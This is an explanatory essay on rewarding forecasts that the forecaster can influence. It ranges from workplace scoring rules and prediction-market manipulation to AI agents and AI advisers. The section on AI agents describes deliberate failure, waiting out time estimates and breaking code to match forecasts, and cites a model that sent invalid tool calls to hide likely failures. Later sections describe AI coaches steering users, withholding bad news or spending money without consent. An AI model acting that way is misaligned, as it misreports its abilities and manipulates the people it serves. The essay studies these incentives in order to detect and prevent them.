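If the manager and the worker collude, both score higher and the company waits twice as long for the work. The company's records would show the manager's estimates as perfect. The agreement depends on trust, because once the manager has announced 20 hours, the worker gains by finishing early. But people who work together for years can reward each other for keeping their promises.

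These scores also discourage the worker from sharing what she knows. If she knows the task takes 8 hours and tells the manager, the estimate falls to 8 and she earns 16 − 8 = 8. If she keeps quiet, the estimate stays at 10 and she earns 20 − 8 = 12.

### Scores that reward honesty and speed

Bacon and colleagues want the worker to share her information and do her best, the manager to announce the average time she expects, and the two of them to have nothing to gain by colluding. They prove that a pair of scores achieves all of this, with each person doing what is best for her given what the other does, exactly when it meets four conditions:

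- The worker's score never rises when she takes longer, whatever the estimate was.
- The two scores added together never rise when she takes longer.
- The manager's expected score is highest when the estimate equals the average time that best effort would take, given what she knows.
- The worker's expected score is highest at that same estimate.

The first pair of scores fails the second condition, because a worker who slows down to meet a long estimate can raise the manager's score by more than she lowers her own. It also fails the fourth condition, because the worker always prefers a longer estimate.

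In their simulations, Bacon and colleagues use a rule that meets the conditions if both people receive it. It is *C* − 2*Tt* + 2*te* − *e*², where *C* is a constant that the company chooses. With *C* equal to *T*², a little algebra turns this into

score = (*T* − *t*)² − (*e* − *t*)².

The first term is a bonus for finishing before the maximum time, and the second is the usual penalty for a wrong estimate. If *T* is 20 hours and the manager estimated 10, the scores are as follows.

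| Hours taken | Speed bonus | Penalty for error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 144 | 4 | 140 |
| 9 | 121 | 1 | 120 |
| 10, as estimated | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | 64 | 4 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Every extra hour lowers the score by 20 points, so a worker who could finish in 8 hours would lose 40 points by stretching the job to match a 10-hour estimate. Colluding is no longer worthwhile either. If the estimate is 20 hours and the job takes 20 hours, each colluder scores 0, compared with an average of 100 for honest work.

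The rule also rewards honest estimates. If the task is equally likely to take 8 or 12 hours, an estimate of 10 earns 100 on average, while an estimate of 8 or 12 earns 96. A worker who knows that the task will take 8 hours earns 144 if she tells the manager and 140 if she doesn't.

A small bonus for speed would not be enough to prevent delay. Suppose the company subtracted 2 points for every hour the job took, plus the squared error. A worker who estimated 10 hours but could finish in 8 would score −20 if she did and −19 if she waited an hour, so she would wait. To remove the incentive to delay for every possible estimate, the company would have to subtract 40 points an hour. In the rule above, the speed bonus always falls at least as fast as waiting could reduce the error penalty.

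The model leaves out the quality of the work. Bacon and colleagues assume that nobody can pass off an unfinished task as complete, so a worker can't gain by rushing out poor work. They also assume that, other things being equal, she doesn't mind working hard, or that the company already gives her reasons to. If she would rather work slowly, the company has to raise the stakes until the score matters more to her than her other preferences.

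### Splitting the job and revising the estimate

A worker can also influence her score by deciding what counts as one task. With *C* at 400, as above, a task that takes 10 hours and matches its estimate earns 100. If she splits it into two independent five-hour parts, each with its own correct estimate, she earns 225 for each, or 450 in total. The company learns nothing useful from the extra estimates. Bacon and colleagues prove that if scores in this family can never be negative, a worker always gains by splitting a task into independent parts.

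The company can prevent this by lowering *C*. With *C* at 0, the whole task earns −300 and the two halves earn −350 together, so she would leave it whole. But a worker who loses points on every task will want to complete fewer of them. Bacon and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for finishing the whole task, large enough to outweigh the worst possible losses. The bonus works only if the company can tell a whole task from a part of one.

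Splitting a task helps when its parts are similar, because the time taken on the first part improves the estimate for the second. With the right *C*, the worker splits the task only if the parts are similar enough to make it worthwhile.

It is hard to reward the team properly if it can revise its estimate during the task. If the company averages the scores of all the estimates, the team can submit many of them just before the task ends, when it knows the answer. If the company asks for estimates at fixed intervals, the team may slow down to fit in another estimate. Bacon and colleagues leave this problem open.

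Bacon and colleagues' work grew out of a system at IBM. From 2009, the company used forms called Blue Sheets to record managers' predictions of the effort needed for software tasks and the actual completion times, and it publicly recognised the top scorers. Bacon and colleagues report that the scoring met none of their four requirements and that the data gave "some evidence of collusion" between workers and managers. They are cautious about the collusion because much of the data came from the employees themselves, and they give no figure for how common it was.

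### Paying forecasters not to do harm

Some forecasters can do more harm than a worker, who can usually only delay a task. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a company that lets its employees bet on whether it will release a product successfully. An employee who bets on failure has a reason to sabotage the product. Shi, Conitzer and Guo also point out that a betting market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism.

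A way of paying forecasters is "principal-aligned" if it never gives anyone a reason to act against the interests of the principal, the person who pays for the forecasts. The quadratic score isn't principal-aligned. If an employee forecasts a 20% chance of a successful release, she earns 0.92 points if the release fails and −0.28 if it succeeds, a difference of 1.2 points. In general, a forecast of *p* earns 4*p* − 2 points more after a success than after a failure, which is negative for every forecast below 50%. If the company adds 2 points for a successful release, the difference becomes 4*p*, which is never negative, so no forecaster can gain by making the product fail. The bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so an honest forecast still gives her the highest expected score.

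The bonus becomes expensive in a market with many forecasters. In one common design, which Boutilier describes, each trader replaces the current forecast with her own, receives the score of her forecast, and pays the score of the one she replaced. These payments cancel along the chain, so the company pays only the score of the final forecast, however many people trade.

Suppose the current forecast of success is 80% and an employee changes it to 30%. She gains 1.10 points if the release fails and loses 0.90 if it succeeds, so it would take a bonus of 2 points for success to remove her incentive to sabotage it. Every other employee who lowered the forecast by as much would need the same bonus, because paying one employee doesn't remove another's incentive.

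Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned arrangement costs more than an ordinary one by a factor proportional to the number of forecasters. A similar result holds when the arrangement has to allow for uncertainty about what the principal wants, or when the forecasters' actions are limited.

### Bettors who change the result

Prediction markets have become a large-scale test of this problem. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price works as a forecast of the event's probability, and anyone who holds it is rewarded if the outcome matches their bet. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, report that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, two companies that run such markets, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

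According to Dai and colleagues, earlier research on manipulation gave little cause for concern because other traders tended to correct a distorted price. That research mostly looked at people who tried to change the forecast, while Dai and colleagues study people who seem to have influenced the event being forecast.

In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Suppose a trader holds 50,000 "up" contracts that cost her 50 cents each. She gains $25,000 if Bitcoin finishes higher and loses $25,000 if it doesn't. If the price is almost level with ten seconds to go, she can buy $2 million of Bitcoin to push the price up. If Bitcoin finishes higher and she then sells what she bought for 0.1% less than she paid, she loses $2,000 on the Bitcoin and gains $25,000 on the contracts.

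Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The jump was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where the contract was priced near even just before the close, when a push is most likely to change the result. In those windows, the price also reversed about a quarter of its last-minute move within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would normally last.

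They then treated the 10% of windows with the most unusual last-minute trading, about 1,600, as the likely cases of manipulation, and looked at what happened when the late trades went against the leading side.

| State of the contract just before the close | Likely manipulation against the leading side | Normal windows |
|---|---|---|
| Near even | The trailing side won 65% of the time | 41% |
| Leading side given a 90–100% chance | The leading side lost 34% of the time | 1% |

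When somebody traded heavily against an almost certain forecast at the end, the forecast was wrong a third of the time. Dai and colleagues argue that this pattern can't come from companies that sell these contracts trading Bitcoin to protect themselves from losses, because a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to protect against and a cautious seller would build up its position gradually.

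Accounts were classified as manipulators based on their profits. Of about 243,000 accounts that traded the contract, 821 gained $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious windows. Nobody observed the account holders' intentions, and some of the 821 may just have been lucky. The heavy late trading and the price reversals are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this classification.

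Polymarket changed the rules in August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported the study. It now settles the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds has only a sixth of its former effect. Dai and colleagues applied their method to the 79 days before the change and found 921 suspected manipulators who made $7.4 million in the suspicious windows. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers picked the accounts for their past success, but late pushes also stopped deciding the results. A longer contract seems to help too. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, trading in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7% and had no detectable effect on the price.

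The Bitcoin traders moved a real price for a few seconds, but other bettors seem to have changed the measurement. In April 2026, Polymarket was taking bets on the highest temperature in Paris, which it settled using a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that the sensor suddenly read 22°C on 6 April, when the afternoon had averaged 18°C, and reached 22°C again on 15 April. A Polymarket user won $14,000 on the first reading, and another bet on the second won $20,000.

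One of the winning bets was about $119 at odds of roughly 1%, according to ITC.ua's *Найгарячіша ставка*, which draws on Bloomberg. The temperature at the sensor rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, and no other station in the Paris area recorded anything similar. Members of a weather association's forum guessed that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer. The French weather service complained to the police, who had not confirmed a cause when Kennedy and colleagues wrote. Clubic's *Polymarket bloqué en France* (2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section opened an inquiry on 4 May, and that in July the French gambling regulator had internet providers block Polymarket because it was unlicensed and didn't check users' identities.

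Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport on 19 April. The switch removes one opportunity to tamper with the reading, but a market that depends on a single reading still gives people a reason to try, and tampering can cost very little compared with the winnings.

In another case, bettors pressured the person who wrote the record. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent at *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem in March 2026, harming nobody. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes death threats from people who had bet on whether an Iranian missile would strike Israel on 10 March and wanted him to rewrite the report. One message, which The Washington Post (2026) reviewed, gave him 90 minutes "to update the lie".

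Some outcomes are so easy to control that a forecaster can bring them about without tampering. In October 2025, people had bet $84,000 on which words would come up in an earnings call held by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Whatever he intended, anyone in his position could predict the words perfectly and profit by betting on them.

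These bettors chose their bets, knew what they stood to gain, and in some cases seem to have broken the law. An AI system trained on a match reward can learn to influence the result without planning to.

### AI agents that forecast their own success

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for instance by writing and running code. Users want to know beforehand how likely it is to succeed, so that they can decide whether to rely on it or check its work. A natural way to teach an agent to predict this is to ask for a forecast before each task and reward it for accuracy. But the agent also does the task, so it can earn the reward by making the result match its forecast.

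Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task if it tries. If it forecasts 70% and does its best, its expected quadratic score is 0.58. If it forecasts 0% and then fails on purpose, it is guaranteed a score of 1. Forecasting 100% and succeeding would also score 1, but the agent can't guarantee success.

Designers would normally also reward the agent for completing tasks. If they add one point for each success, the expected rewards depend on how hard the task is.

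| Chance of success if the agent tries | Honest forecast and best effort, accuracy score only | The same, with a point for success | Forecast of 0% and deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

With the extra point, the agent does best by trying tasks it has more than a 50% chance of completing and giving up on the rest. Its users would see it complete most of the tasks it expects to complete and predict its failures perfectly. They couldn't tell from this record that it could have completed some of the tasks it had said it was certain to fail.

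A bonus of two points for each success would be enough to make trying worthwhile at any level of difficulty, for the same reason that a 2-point bonus protects a product from sabotage. Shi and colleagues' overpayment is less of a problem here, because training points cost the developers no money. But a large bonus makes the reward for accuracy harder to learn from. A forecast that is wrong by 10 percentage points lowers the score by only 0.02 on average, so the agent would need many more examples to learn to forecast well. The bonus also requires someone who can recognise a good result.

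Time estimates raise the same problem. An agent that forecasts 20 minutes for a task and finishes in 5 can make its forecast accurate by waiting another 15, and unlike an employee, who might get bored, it loses nothing by waiting. Likewise, if an agent forecasts that its code will pass 8 of 10 tests and the code passes 9, the agent could make its forecast accurate by breaking the code so that one more test fails.

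Deliberate failure might be easier for an agent to learn than ways of steering a student. An untrained agent already fails at many tasks, so it would soon make a low forecast and then fail, which earns nearly the full reward. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen both the low forecasts and whatever the agent did before it failed.

The arithmetic doesn't show that agents do this, and the experiments by Krueger, Hudson and Williams and their colleagues can't settle the matter because none of them had a system forecast its own success at a task and then carry out the task. The nearest case is Cursor's model Composer, which kept likely failures off its record by sending invalid instructions to its tools. Composer made no forecasts, and it was spoiling work that it would probably have got wrong anyway. But it learned from real users' tasks, without anyone trying to teach it, that a certain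 kind of failure was better for its score than an honest attempt.

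## Help in carrying out advice compared with steering

Users often want an adviser to help make its advice come true. For example, a woman asks an AI running coach how to get fit. The coach recommends the city marathon in October and forecasts that she will finish it, and she signs up. She expects the coach to plan her runs, remind her about them and persuade her to run on wet evenings. If it only forecast her result, she would look for another coach.

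A coach's reminder is follow-through when it helps the user carry out a plan they have adopted and still endorse. The same reminder, sent at the same time, could also be steering if the coach sends it to make its forecast come true. When the user and the adviser both want the advice to succeed, it isn't obvious that rewarding the adviser for recommendations that come true does any harm.

### An argument that match rewards are harmless

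The argument has three premises.

1. The user wants the outcome that the adviser recommended.
2. Influence that brings about an outcome she wants is help.
3. A match reward pays only for influence that brings about the recommended outcome.

It follows that a match reward encourages only help. This is true in many ordinary cases. In the first weeks, a coach rewarded when the runner finishes the marathon would send much the same reminders as a coach rewarded for how well the runner's life goes. The second premise needs qualifying because the coach could also get her to the finish by lying to her. The main problem, though, is the first premise, which is true on the day she signs up but may be false by August.

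Let *m* be the value to her of running the marathon and *b* the value of doing something else instead. If the coach's reminders raise the chance that she finishes by 20 percentage points, the coach's expected match reward rises by 0.2. Her expected gain is 0.2 × (*m* − *b*), which is negative if *b* is greater than *m*.

| Situation | Worth of the marathon, *m* | Worth of the alternative, *b* | Coach's gain from reminders | Her gain |
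|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is as good as she thought | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| The advice was wrong, because long evening runs ruin her sleep | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Her aim has changed, and she wants her evenings for a new baby | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| A better option appears, a relay team with her friends | 10 | 14 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The coach's gain is the same in every row because neither *m* nor *b* affects its reward. A coach with a value reward would send the reminders in the first case and stop in the others.

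The runner can tell the coach that she has changed her mind. Many users will do this, which limits the damage. But if she has an 80% chance of finishing, withdrawing lowers the coach's expected reward by 0.8, so the coach has a reason to make withdrawing awkward or to persuade her that she still wants to run.

### Accounts of manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most philosophical accounts of when influence becomes manipulation into three groups. Some treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion.

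Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold a well-known version of the first view, that manipulation is hidden influence, which works in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Roessler and Susser (2019) add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They think the damage to people's autonomy goes deeper than any loss of money. On this view, a coach that learned she runs when she feels lonely, and secretly timed its messages for lonely evenings, would be manipulating her even if she ended up fitter and happier.

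The usual objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are easy to notice and still seem manipulative. Accounts that define manipulation as a kind of pressure handle these cases better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. A coach that tells the runner every evening how disappointed it is would be using the same method.

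The philosopher Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, a trickery-like account that fits match rewards closely. A coach that pushes equally hard whether the marathon is worth 10 or 2 to the runner fails to track her reasons, though "deliberately" is hard to apply to a trained system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but acknowledges that nobody agrees on how to measure this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other places to look for intention: the system's designers, the product, the user, or the effects that somebody could have foreseen. A company that rewards a coach whenever its customers finish the marathon can foresee that the coach may push injured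 runners, whatever goes on inside the model.

Carroll and colleagues use intent as one of four dimensions of manipulation, along with whether the system has an incentive to influence people, how far people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. They reject the idea that all intentional influence is manipulative. Their example is a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't affect what she believes. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't assent.

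### Five tests

These accounts disagree about definitions, but they point to practical questions that a user or a designer could ask about an adviser.

One test for steering is whether the adviser would push as hard for the opposite plan if the user chose it. Suppose the coach recommended the marathon and the runner decided to swim instead. A coach that helps her carry out her plans would start reminding her about the pool. If the reminders stop, or keep drifting back to running, the coach is steering her toward its own recommendation. A designer can test this by having simulated users accept or reject the same advice and counting the messages each one gets. The comparison is fair only if the two plans are about equally good, since a decent coach would put less effort into helping somebody run on a broken foot. An adviser can also pass this test and still behave badly, since one rewarded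 for keeping people busy might push every plan too hard.

**Does the adviser report news that counts against its own advice?** Data from the runner's watch suggests she is overtraining. If the coach tells her, she may rest, and her chance of finishing might fall from 80% to 50%. The coach's expected reward would then be 0.3 lower than if it had stayed silent. Designers can plant news like this in a trial and check whether the coach tells the user promptly and in plain words. Somebody who has made a difficult commitment may not want to hear about every tempting alternative, so she can ask the coach in advance to mention injuries and health risks but not other races.

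One test is whether the user can see the means and refuse them. Reminders pass because she can understand what they are for without knowing the psychology behind them, and she can switch them off. A message that pretends to come from a friend fails, as do guilt-tripping messages that resume whenever she mutes them. Visibility helps because people do turn down advice they find weak. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly.

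An adviser can give effective help without using hidden methods. In 2006 the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of "if-then" plans, such as "if it is Tuesday and I have finished work, then I will run". Making such a plan improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations on average. If results follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74% of people without a plan. Effects outside the laboratory can be much smaller. Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported in 2011 that asking employees to write down the date and time when they would get a flu vaccine raised the vaccination rate from 33% to about 37%. In both cases people made the plans themselves and could ignore them.

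**Is the change reversible?** The user will only find out later if the advice was wrong, her aim has changed or there is a better option, so she needs to be able to go back. She can cancel a reminder in a second, but may be unable to get back a job that she gave up to train. Changes in habits and beliefs are harder to judge because she may not notice them. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days, and found that seeking advice from AI could change how willing people said they were to ask other people for it. A runner who stops asking anyone but her coach for advice won't hear from people who might have told her to reconsider.

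An adviser may measure success differently from its user. The coach's company may count finishers while the user cares about her health, and these measures can diverge even if nobody lies to her. A large trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, shows what such a gap might look like.

### When people follow advice and feel no better

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in the UK and had each talk with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed hobbies. The first eight differed in how the researchers had instructed the model, for instance whether it had personal details about the participant. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everybody whether they had followed the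 model's advice.

| Measure | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being just after the conversation | Slightly lower than the hobby group | |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No detectable difference from the hobby group | |

People didn't become more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% said they had followed even advice that the researchers' automated grading rated as high-stakes. A company rewarded for compliance would have counted these conversations as a clear success, even though they had no lasting advantage for well-being over a chat about hobbies.

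People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who were already motivated to change may have been more likely both to act and to feel better. People whose model had personal details were slightly more likely to follow its advice than those whose model had none (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was also slightly better.

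An exploratory analysis found that people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them or sought their approval. This is only a correlation, but reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance would pick up this kind of pattern.

The trial can't show that steering happened, because nobody rewarded GPT-4o for getting its advice followed. It covered a single conversation, and people reported their own behaviour. It had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little. It does show that a high rate of compliance is poor evidence of benefit. Gausen (2025), a researcher at the same institute, describes a starker gap in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. In studies of AI companions, people sought more companionship while enjoying it less.

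### A hopeful prognosis

Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of walking unaided within a year if she does her exercises occasionally, and a 60% chance if she does them daily. Her doctor says, "You'll be walking by next summer," because he thinks sounding certain will make her work harder. If his forecast gets her to exercise daily instead of occasionally, it raises her chance by 20 percentage points, and walking is what she wants.

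He does well on two of the tests. His measure of success is the same as hers, and nothing he has done is physically irreversible. But she can't see the means he uses, because the forecast works only as long as she doesn't know it is exaggerated. He also has to keep exaggerating, because if she is progressing slowly after six months, honest news would undo the effect. Meanwhile she may rely on the forecast for other decisions, such as turning down a ground-floor flat that she has a 40% chance of needing even if she exercises daily.

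The political theorist Robert Goodin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed identifying manipulation by asking whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the person's putative will, roughly what we would presume she wants. The doctor's case is hard because his forecast is deceptive, but the patient might later say she was glad of it. He could avoid the problem by giving her both figures, which is encouraging as well as true. If she has told him that she doesn't want to hear figures, he can encourage her without any.

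A milder version is to choose the more cheerful of two true statements. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the defence that the doctor has to put it one way or the other. It gives the example of a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door, and argues that he isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. A doctor who gives both figures still has to put one first, but the order influences the patient much less than hearing only one figure would.

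The doctor lies only by overstating her chances, because he wants her to walk. An AI adviser rewarded when its forecasts come true would earn just as much reward by forecasting that she won't walk and letting her lose heart.

### A non-refundable booking

The running coach has access to the runner's bank card. In June it pays £200 for a race weekend that she can't cancel, and tells her this will help her commit.

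People sometimes want an arrangement that is hard to undo. In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who didn't, and the effect persisted at a surprise test after a year. The account is a commitment device, which works because it is hard to undo, so it fails the reversibility test by design. But only 11% of the smokers who were offered the account signed up, so if an adviser imposed one on everybody, a large majority would not have chosen it.

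The booking can leave the runner worse off if something better turns up. Suppose the race weekend is worth £300 to her and costs £200, a gain of £100. In August her friends invite her on a trip that is worth £350 to her and costs £150, a gain of £200. Without the booking, she would go with her friends. With it, she has already spent the £200 for the race and can't get it back, so the race now offers her £300 at no further cost, while the trip offers a gain of £200. She sensibly chooses the race and ends up £100 worse off than if the coach hadn't booked. The coach gets its match without pressuring or deceiving her in August.

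If she asked for the booking, knew the terms and chose the amount, the booking is follow-through, even if she later regrets it. If the coach proposed it, she should have been able to say no before it paid, and a careful coach would have looked for a race that refunds injured runners. If the coach paid first and told her afterwards "to help you commit", she had never made a commitment. The booking is then one of the actions, like changing a calendar, that an adviser can take without persuading anybody.

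### A late better offer

A career adviser recommends that a client take a job at company A, and she tells the company that she will. He gets a bonus if she starts work there. A week before she signs the contract, company B offers her a better-paid job. The adviser tells her, truthfully, that B dismissed staff last year and that changing her mind now would annoy A. He doesn't mention that B's staff are usually promoted sooner.

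The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exaggerating the merits of one option and understating those of another as a typical manipulative tactic. It probably works best when the target believes she is getting objective advice, as this client does. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation similarly, as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. It cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives shifted people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Those changes were short-term and may not have affected any decision as large as the choice of a job.

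The adviser might still be right to recommend job A. Suppose A is worth 60 to the client, and job B is worth 75 if it lasts but only 20 if B dismisses her. If the chance of dismissal is 20%, B is worth 64 on average and she should take it. If the chance is 40%, B is worth 53 and she should stay with A. The two jobs are worth the same when the chance is about 27%. An honest adviser could therefore recommend A because he estimates that the risk is higher than that. An adviser who thinks only of his bonus recommends A whatever the risk is, and gains by convincing her that it is above 27%.

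From a single conversation, the client can't easily tell which kind of adviser she has. Swapping the order of the offers would help her tell. If she had accepted B first and A had arrived late, an honest adviser would still have told her about the dismissals and the promotions, and he would have compared the two jobs in the same way, except that she would be breaking her word to a different employer. She could also ask him for the best case for B, or ask whether anybody pays him if she takes A. The second question is harder for an AI adviser to answer, because it may not know what its developers rewarded.

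### The view that no sharp line exists

Sceptics can say that all these tests rely on matters of degree. Good coaches nag, appeal to pride and choose which facts to mention first. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs work partly by frightening people, and dressing up for an interview tells the employer little about how somebody usually dresses, but few people would call either manipulative. Accounts that treat manipulation as a form of pressure place it on a continuum between persuasion and coercion, and a minority of philosophers doubt that the varied things we call manipulation share a definition.

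Carroll and colleagues find similar difficulties in each of their four dimensions. People rarely understand how an AI system works, so some of its influence is nearly always hidden, and it is unclear which parts matter. Judging harm requires comparing how the person changed with how they would otherwise have changed, and deciding which changes are good. They conclude that no consensus definition exists.

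The sceptics are right that cases in the middle of the range are hard to classify. Reasonable people will disagree about the doctor's hopeful forecast, and a sixth reminder in a week might be support for one runner and harassment for another. But a coach that hides signs of overtraining is clearly steering, and one that sends a reminder its user asked for is clearly helping. The flaw in the match reward doesn't depend on where the line falls, because a designer can see that *m* and *b* are missing from the formula without classifying any messages.

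The difficulty is more serious for the definition of follow-through, which requires that the user still endorses the plan, because the coach may have produced that endorsement. After four months of messages about what marathon runners are like, she may sincerely want to be one, and she will then pass every test that depends on asking her. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. If the runner said in June that she wanted to run three times a week and keep her weekends free, and by October she runs six times and approves, comparing the two answers at least shows that something changed. The comparison doesn't settle which answer should count, since people also develop new enthusiasms without a coach, but a company that profits from the October answer shouldn't make that decision.

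## Telling foresight from influence

If a college's adviser was right about 80% of its students last year, it may have judged the students well, or its forecasts may have come true because students heard them. To tell these apart, the college needs to know how accurate the same forecasts would have been if nobody had heard them.

### The same forecast, sealed and delivered

The college can find out by sealing some forecasts, meaning that the adviser records them but nobody who could act on them sees them until the results are out. Suppose that half of the students pass, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The adviser's forecasts of a pass or a fail are right 60% of the time when the college seals them and 80% of the time when students hear them. Then:

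- influence = accuracy when delivered − accuracy when sealed = 80% − 60% = 20 points
- foresight = accuracy when sealed − accuracy by chance = 60% − 50% = 10 points

Two-thirds of this adviser's advantage over a coin comes from influence. Other advisers could divide up quite differently.

| Adviser | Accuracy when sealed | Accuracy when delivered | Foresight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges students well and changes nothing | 80% | 80% | 30 | 0 |
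| The adviser in the example | 60% | 80% | 10 | 20 |
| Guesses, but students live up to its guesses | 50% | 80% | 0 | 30 |
| Judges students well and gives warnings that work | 80% | 55% | 30 | −25 |

A match reward pays the first three advisers equally and the fourth one least, although the fourth forecasts as well as the first.

The 20 points are a net figure. Among 1,000 students, delivering the forecasts made 200 more come true, but it might have caused 250 to come true and 50 to fail. The figure also counts every kind of influence, so a forecast that comes true because of a reminder the student asked for counts the same as one that comes true because of a lie. To decide whether it was steering students, the college would still have to look at how the adviser influenced them.

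Sealing an honest forecast can also make it less accurate. If a forecast of 80% is right only because the student hears it, it will be too high when the college keeps it from her.

### Ways to measure the difference

| Method | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Seal every forecast for a term, then start delivering them | Foresight in the first term, foresight and influence together in the second | Nothing else changes between the terms |
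| Seal a random half of the forecasts | Average influence | Advice to one student doesn't affect another |
| Give people random or slightly altered forecasts | How strongly outcomes respond to what the adviser says | Effects on different people don't cancel out |
| Look at people who couldn't act on the advice | A rough estimate of influence | Those people are otherwise typical |
| Watch what happens after the influence ends | Which part of the effect lasts | Influence fades and information doesn't |

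Hospitals already use the first method. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes "silent" evaluation as testing a model on new cases in the place where staff will use it, without affecting patient care. Hospitals usually do this to check that the model works there. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* quotes a hospital AI specialist who says many models fail when hospitals introduce them, and a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. A silent trial measures accuracy without influence, so a hospital could subtract that figure from the accuracy after launch to estimate the effect of influence. But a bad flu season or a change of staff between the two periods would distort the result.

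Sealing forecasts at random avoids this problem because the two groups go through the same term. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that a randomly chosen "hold-out set" of patients, whose risk scores nobody uses, would emulate a clinical trial of the scores. The adviser should make each forecast before anybody decides whether to seal it. If it knew which forecasts the college would seal, it could be honest in those and exaggerate in the rest, and the two groups of forecasts would differ in more than whether they were sealed.

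Students who received advice and ignored it cannot replace a hold-out set, because they are rarely typical. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) similarly rules out using patients who received a risk score but no treatment. Students who missed their forecasts because of an email failure would make a fairer comparison, since the failure would affect students regardless of their prospects.

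### Giving people random predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* tests for influence before anybody has trained or deployed a model. The procedure, called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, works for yes-or-no predictions and has four steps:

1. For each person, toss a fair coin to decide whether the prediction is "yes" or "no".
2. Deliver the prediction and wait for the outcome.
3. Count the outcomes in a two-by-two table of predictions against results.
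4. Use a standard statistical test, such as the chi-squared test, to check whether the results differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. If they do, the predictions affect outcomes.

The coin is essential because a real adviser forecasts a pass for strong students and a fail for weak ones, so the two groups would get different results even if nobody read the forecasts. Random forecasts make the groups alike, on average, in everything except what people heard.

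The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If *a* is the pass rate among students told that they will fail and *b* the rate among those told that they will pass, the estimated minimum for each group is

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

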